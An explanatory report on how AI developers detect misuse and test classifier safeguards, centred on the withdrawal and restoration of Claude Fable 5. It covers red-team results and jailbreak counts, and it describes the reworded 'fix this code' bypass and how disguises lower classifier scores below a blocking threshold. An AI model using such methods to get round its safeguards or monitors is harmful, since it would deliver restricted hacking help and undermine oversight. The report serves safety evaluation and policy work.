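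Developers can also search old conversations for misuse that they have only recently learned to recognise. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Such searches are possible only if the developer has kept the conversations. Some business customers pay for the developer to keep none of their data, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. The platform that served virologists used an arrangement of this kind to hide its traffic.

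Privacy limits how thoroughly developers can search for misuse, even where records exist. Finding one more person misusing a model may require staff to read thousands of strangers' conversations about their health, work or families. A developer can reduce this intrusion by having a model read the conversations first and showing staff only the most concerning ones, but the estimate of misuse will then leave out whatever the model misses.

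No single developer can see misuse that is spread over several models. One company that ran fake dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, another developer's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. No individual Claude conversation revealed the fraud. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can also look for another that will comply. Anthropic shares findings with other developers, which helps once somebody has noticed a case.

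Outsiders know little about how much in-house monitoring misses. In July 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* noted that there was no public evaluation of the systems that companies such as Anthropic use. Since then, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, have tested a monitor that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The monitor reads the model's internal activity, as does the probe in Anthropic's final classifier system.

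The researchers replayed attacks by an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Without the monitor, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded. The monitor caught about 93% of these successes, leaving 0.56% of attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still escaped detection. The automated attacker had no feedback from the monitor, so a real attacker who could learn from being blocked would probably do better.

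### Testing a classifier before it can block anyone

A developer can measure a new classifier's false alarms on live traffic without affecting users by doing a silent run, also called a shadow deployment. The new classifier receives the same conversations as the old one and records what it would have blocked, while the old one continues to make the decisions. Reviewers then focus on the conversations where the two disagree. This way, the developer can find out before switching classifiers if the new one would block, for example, thousands of chemistry students.

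Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's 0.05% refusal rate in a silent run of this kind. Some of the flags counted in that rate may have been correct, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of queries.

Live traffic can give quite different results from a public test set. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt old design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, both refused less than that, and the old design refused about twice as often as the exchange classifier. The public test set alone would have overstated the burden on users and suggested that the two systems were equally inconvenient.

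The difference was larger for Reflection AI's monitor. Alfano and colleagues tuned it to flag 5% of a deliberately difficult collection of harmless sessions. It then flagged 18 of 3,217 recorded sessions of ordinary coding work (0.56%). A stricter setting reduced this to three sessions (0.09%).

Depending on the setting, these rates look similar to or much worse than Anthropic's 0.05%, but they are measured per session rather than per query. A long coding session gives a monitor many chances to make a mistake. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a session of 11 queries would have about a 0.55% chance of at least one. Developers should report both rates, because an engineer loses more than one answer when a false alarm stops an agent halfway through a night's work.

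Changes in how people use a model can also expose weaknesses that do not appear in laboratory data. Google DeepMind found that misuse detectors trained on short inputs did not work reliably on very long ones (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Alfano and colleagues similarly found that real deployment data was harder for their monitor than the conversations they had generated for training.

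Comparing old and new classifiers on the same material can show an improvement even when nobody knows how much misuse there is. OpenAI did this with user-uploaded images before releasing a new detector for child abuse material. According to Newsroom America, it estimated that the new detector would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old detector had flagged 1,000 images, 250 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including about 250 abusive ones. Reviewers would check about half as many images, and each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be correct. The comparison does not measure how many abusive images both detectors missed.

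A silent run has the same blind spot, and it provides even less evidence about determined attackers. The new classifier blocks nobody, so nobody rewords a request, opens a new account or shares a way around it. The developer learns how the classifier would have treated last month's users, but still needs a red team to find out how attackers will respond once blocking is switched on.

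## Claude Fable 5 before and after its release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after its staff, two governments and private testers had attacked the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had got round the safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users. Anthropic re-released it on 1 July with a new classifier.

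### The design

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the safeguards keep ordinary customers from using the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, without safeguards, the model wrote a complete working exploit in 88.4% of trials on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers blocked requests in Anthropic's apps.

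The cyber safeguards combine a probe with a separate language model, as did the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Anthropic trained the safeguards on harmful exchanges and on attacks from automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model works as an agent. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 undisguised attempts to write exploits, after an average of 27 turns.

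Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model. An invented example shows how the margin can stop a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a disguise lowers any score by 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, a harmful request that normally scores 0.6 gets through because the disguise lowers its score to 0.4. If the threshold is 0.3, the classifier still blocks it. The same disguise would get a routine security question through by lowering its score from 0.45 to 0.25, but an attacker would gain little from the answer. Anthropic calls this kind of bypass a minor jailbreak. The larger margin also inconveniences honest users, because the classifier now blocks their requests that score between 0.3 and 0.5.

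At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines cybersecurity with biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and it does not separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the false-positive rate for security work.

### The tests before release

For the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most of the testers worked from these tasks.

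| Tester | System attacked | Published effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws; sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
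| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
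| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

Participants in the public bounty spent the 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe, although press reports said they were attacking Fable 5 itself. They could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers may be able to do both. The private bounty did use Fable 5, but Anthropic acknowledges that identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts.

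AISI's result is the least reassuring in the table. Its testers needed only hours to get answers to single questions, and they were still extending the attack when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic said in its launch post that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. But AISI warned that its times for Fable 5 do not measure how robust the model is relative to others, because the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

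Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reported a total of thousands of hours of testing by the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. The published efforts add up to little more than 1,100 hours, assuming testers worked eight-hour days. Anthropic did not say how the remaining hours were divided, how many tasks the tests included, or what the US government's testers tried and found.

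*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the research institute Simula, makes a similar complaint about the system card as a whole, pointing out that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal methods or on set-ups the public cannot use. It adds that this is common among AI companies, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare.

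### Release and withdrawal

Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon's researchers began testing Fable 5 soon after the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking skills of every company's frontier models were a concern.

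Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it does not share the details. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a withdrawal. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials.

On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its foreign staff. By about 10 p.m., the company had shut off both models for everyone.

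### What the bypass produced

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who reviewed it at Anthropic's request. According to Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but did repair it, which requires finding the flaws first. The researchers then turned the model's output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs.

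Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Moussouris's view that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. But a script that tests a repair by triggering the flaw may also be useful to an attacker. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

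Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. Because the researchers had used known or planted flaws, the comparison does not show whether the technique would have led Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

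### The case for the controls and the case against

The government's reasons are known mainly from unnamed officials. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Herrera and Nolan report that officials also said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities.

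One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat to national security because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This partly answers Anthropic's point about weaker models. Bypassing a weak model's safeguards gives an attacker only that model's help, while the same bypass of Fable 5 might give access to Mythos 5's skills. The argument depends on how many of those skills the technique could unlock. A US official later said the government had run its own tests, but did not give the results.

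The government also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with its thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond an approved list, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The jailbreak may therefore have been only part of the reason for the controls.

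Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop every developer from launching new models. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If so, no developer could have complied, because nobody knows how to build such safeguards.

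About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that several other models could review code in the same way and that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic's comparison supports the first claim, but the second is overstated, at least for writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which divides exploit writing into measurable steps, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps and GPT-5.5 completed 34%. CyberScoop reported that some lawmakers who favour closer scrutiny of AI, including Senator Mark Warner, also criticised the decision.

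CNAS did not take a side on how serious the bypass was. It recommended a permanent process for assessing reported attacks. CAISI (the American testing centre) and the NSA would reproduce an attack, try it on other companies' models and rate it before the government chose a response. The rating would cover how many kinds of request the attack works on, whether it keeps working through a long task, how dangerous the help it unlocks is, and how many people could obtain the technique.

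### Had the testers seen it?

The published results do not show whether anyone asked Fable 5 to repair vulnerable code before the launch, but testers had found problems at least as serious. AISI's jailbreak produced answers about finding and exploiting flaws, and sometimes several steps of an attack. ALICE had noticed inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, and Anthropic later described Amazon's finding as a borderline case.

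Anthropic published both results and released the model anyway. It had never expected the safeguards to stop every attack. Its stated aim was for them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and for monitoring to catch whatever got through.

The design of the tests also made this behaviour easy to overlook. Anthropic's tasks were attacks, such as building ransomware, and a tester succeeded by getting the model to finish one. Repairing vulnerable code was not an attack, so a tester who got Fable 5 to do it would have had no jailbreak to report. Amazon's researchers compared two requests that needed much the same skill and found that the model refused one and accepted the other.

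That was a weakness in robustness, since rewording a request got the model to do closely related work. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the work was dangerous enough to count as a failure. Anthropic had encouraged a strict reading in its launch post by saying that Opus 4.8 would answer instead when the classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity. A customer who got security help from Fable 5 could therefore reasonably conclude that a safeguard had failed.

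Anthropic published its four categories of cyber request only after the model returned. Amazon's result falls into three of them. The repairs were benign, the search for flaws was low-risk, and the exploit was high-risk.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could not settle the question either. Anthropic had deliberately built its own tests from tasks that weaker models could usually complete, and it still counted a completed task as a successful jailbreak. Those tasks were useful for testing whether someone could get past the safeguards. Amazon's finding deserved the same treatment, and a further test of what else the technique could unlock.

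### The repair, the retest and the promises

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by 14 June, but the talks were at an impasse two days later. The company then worked with the government on the classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says what occasionally gets through is too vague to help an attacker.

CAISI's favourable verdict on the old and new safeguards is known only from Anthropic's account. A US official gave a less flattering account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), saying that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more, and that the heads of various agencies then gradually gave their approval.

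Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can withstand most attacks and still fail against one technique. But Anthropic's summary of CAISI's verdict doesn't give attack success rates, methods or hours of testing, so readers cannot tell whether CAISI tested new variants of the bypass or only the original. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the repair as a single filter tuned to one technique.

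Moussouris had warned that a repair would make the model less useful to defenders. To some extent it did, because it caused more false positives in routine coding.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic made four promises for the future:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help.
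- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let it test the repaired safeguards, and share threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that, according to a letter from Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to actively look for and address security risks in the models. Anthropic's published promises do not set a minimum testing time or a pass mark, or commit anyone to publishing the results. The government would probably learn of the next bypass sooner, but it could still disagree with Anthropic about whether the bypass mattered.

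### Later findings

Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but by then the public had been able to use the model for less than four days. Outsiders had reported other jailbreaks in that time. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks known to the bounty programme 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The withdrawal cut the testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum.

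Anthropic's unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks on cyber requests, and none had worked. Both results can be true if 0DIN's techniques were not public or worked on subjects other than cyber. The number of jailbreaks also does not measure how much help each one gave.

0DIN's figures for older models are more favourable to Anthropic. 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, about eight times as many as for Fable 5. Anthropic's own automated attacker succeeded about a tenth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. The measures differ, but both suggest that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8.

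Anthropic disputed the answers that the hacker Pliny the Liberator had posted. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Blocked requests can go to Opus 4.8, so anyone reporting a jailbreak of Fable 5 needs to record which model answered.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the restored model in its July leaderboard, which used only fixed attacks. The number of reports that Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks had received by early December does not appear to be public, and AISI does not appear to have published the outcome of the attack it was still developing at launch. These two results would be the most informative about whether a determined attacker can turn a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 into a complete attack.

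Anthropic has since changed what the safeguards are meant to block. According to the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, the safeguards still cover the same risky dual-use exchanges, but the model will now find vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic had already allowed in Claude Opus 5. Customers can therefore ask openly for the kind of security review that Fable 5 refused to give Amazon's researchers.
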